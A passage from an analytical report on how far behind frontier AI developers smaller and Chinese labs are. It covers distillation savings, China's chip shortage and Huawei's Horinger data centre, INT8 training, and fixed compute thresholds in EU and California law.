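An 11-fold gain in under six months is too fast to attribute to general software progress alone. GPT-5's compute figure is speculative and could be far too high. Moonshot's model may do better on the index's tests than on other work, and Moonshot may have trained it on the outputs of stronger models.

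According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the performance index since 2023 came from the United States. Larger budgets probably explain much of that lead, but American companies also have advantages in talent and access to chips, and the index doesn't measure how much each factor contributes.

Open weights also let people use a capability without paying to train it. By August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the performance of frontier models within a year. This doesn't mean that anyone could have trained one on such a card.

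### What distillation contributes

A saving closes the gap between two developers only if it helps the poorer one more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to the ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power might keep up.

A company with less money is unlikely to catch up by inventing better methods alone, because richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, and several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leaders can copy their rivals too, and building a copied idea into a new model takes months, during which the leader improves further.

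Distillation favours followers more, since only they have a stronger model to learn from. A follower often trains on text that the stronger model generated instead of on that model's full output probabilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation can require little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

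How much compute distillation saves depends on the task. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH, a mathematics test | GPQA, a graduate-level science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

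The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 in mathematics but scored almost a third lower in science. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of a hundred or more in mathematics, but only several-fold in science.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation yields a several-fold saving for broad capabilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but its developers changed other things too, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. A leading developer can also limit distillation by keeping its best models private. A distilled model still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

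A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold. In the earlier example with threefold software progress, this would cut the lag from 10 months to about 5. That is close to the measured lags, but other combinations of compute, methods and test-taking skill could produce the same figure.

### China's shortage of chips

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

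Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the estimates behind that comparison:

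| Horinger | August 2026 | Early 2028 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 141,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 351 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $13.3 billion |

The site is still large enough for a very big training run. It could perform about 2.5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is about 40 times Kimi K2.5's training compute and half of Grok 4's. This estimate assumes 40% utilization and a 16-bit peak of roughly half the 8-bit peak. It also assumes that one developer has the whole site and that Huawei's chips work together as efficiently as Nvidia's usually do. In practice, China's shortage probably limits experiments and service to users at least as much as it limits the size of a single run.

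Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times its domestic memory supply would raise that to only about 11%. Chinese developers can still rent chips abroad, so Huawei's output does not set a firm limit on their training.

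### Whom INT8 training helps

INT8 training is most useful on chips that have fast integer arithmetic but no FP8, such as Nvidia's A100 and RTX 3090. A large company with newer chips can get a similar saving from FP8. With either format, a 1.32-fold speedup would save the large company about $1 billion on a $4.3 billion run and a smaller developer about $270,000 on a $1.1 million run. Both save the same percentage, so the ratio between their costs doesn't change.

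Developers with older chips that lack FP8 support would benefit most from INT8 pretraining, but the evidence is weakest for them. Researchers measured the largest speedups on the RTX 4090, which also supports FP8, and smaller ones on the A100 and A800, which don't. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of INT8 and 16-bit pretraining on a large cluster of older chips.

INT8 training can make small-scale research and fine-tuning noticeably cheaper, but it can't replace the large cluster needed to train a frontier model. Suppose a university has eight RTX 4090 cards running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Repeating the largest published INT8 experiment, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model, would take about 79 days in 16 bits and 53 days with a 1.5-fold speedup from INT8. Training Kimi K2.5 would take about 350 years in 16 bits and 230 years with the same speedup, even if the model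 fitted on the cards.

Some large developers could also benefit from INT8 training. The Ascend 910B and 910C chips at Horinger support INT8 but not FP8. The 7% comparison with Colossus 2 uses 8-bit speeds, so a developer training at Horinger in 16 bits would be further behind a rival that uses FP8. INT8 could make up part of that difference, though this is inferred from the chips' specifications rather than measured.

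### Fixed compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. According to Epoch AI, the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the law by training in INT8.

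A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, because models need fewer operations to reach a given capability. If software progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.7×10^23 in three years, far below the EU threshold. GPT-4 is above that threshold, but Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher, is already below it by the estimate above. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that many leading models may also fall below California's threshold.

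Cheaper computation has the opposite effect, because more developers can afford a training run large enough to cross the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models while covering more developers.

One argument for a threshold is that it needs to catch only the first models with a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will usually discover such capabilities first, so overseeing them can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments can prepare defences before other developers catch up. Judging by the measured lags, they often have less than a year to do so, and they may have even less time if the leader releases its weights or a rival steals them.

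Compute is also practical as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, but can test a model's abilities only after training has begun. Lawmakers can combine it with other criteria. The EU Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate models that were trained with less compute but have similar capabilities. California places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

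How lawmakers should update the threshold depends on what they want the law to cover. To keep covering capabilities that take 10^25 FLOP to train today, they would have to lower it to 3.7×10^23 FLOP in three years. A training run of that size would cost about $500,000 even at today's illustrative prices, so the law would apply to many small developers. If lawmakers want to cover only the frontier, they would have to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, and other rules would have to cover older capabilities that are still dangerous.
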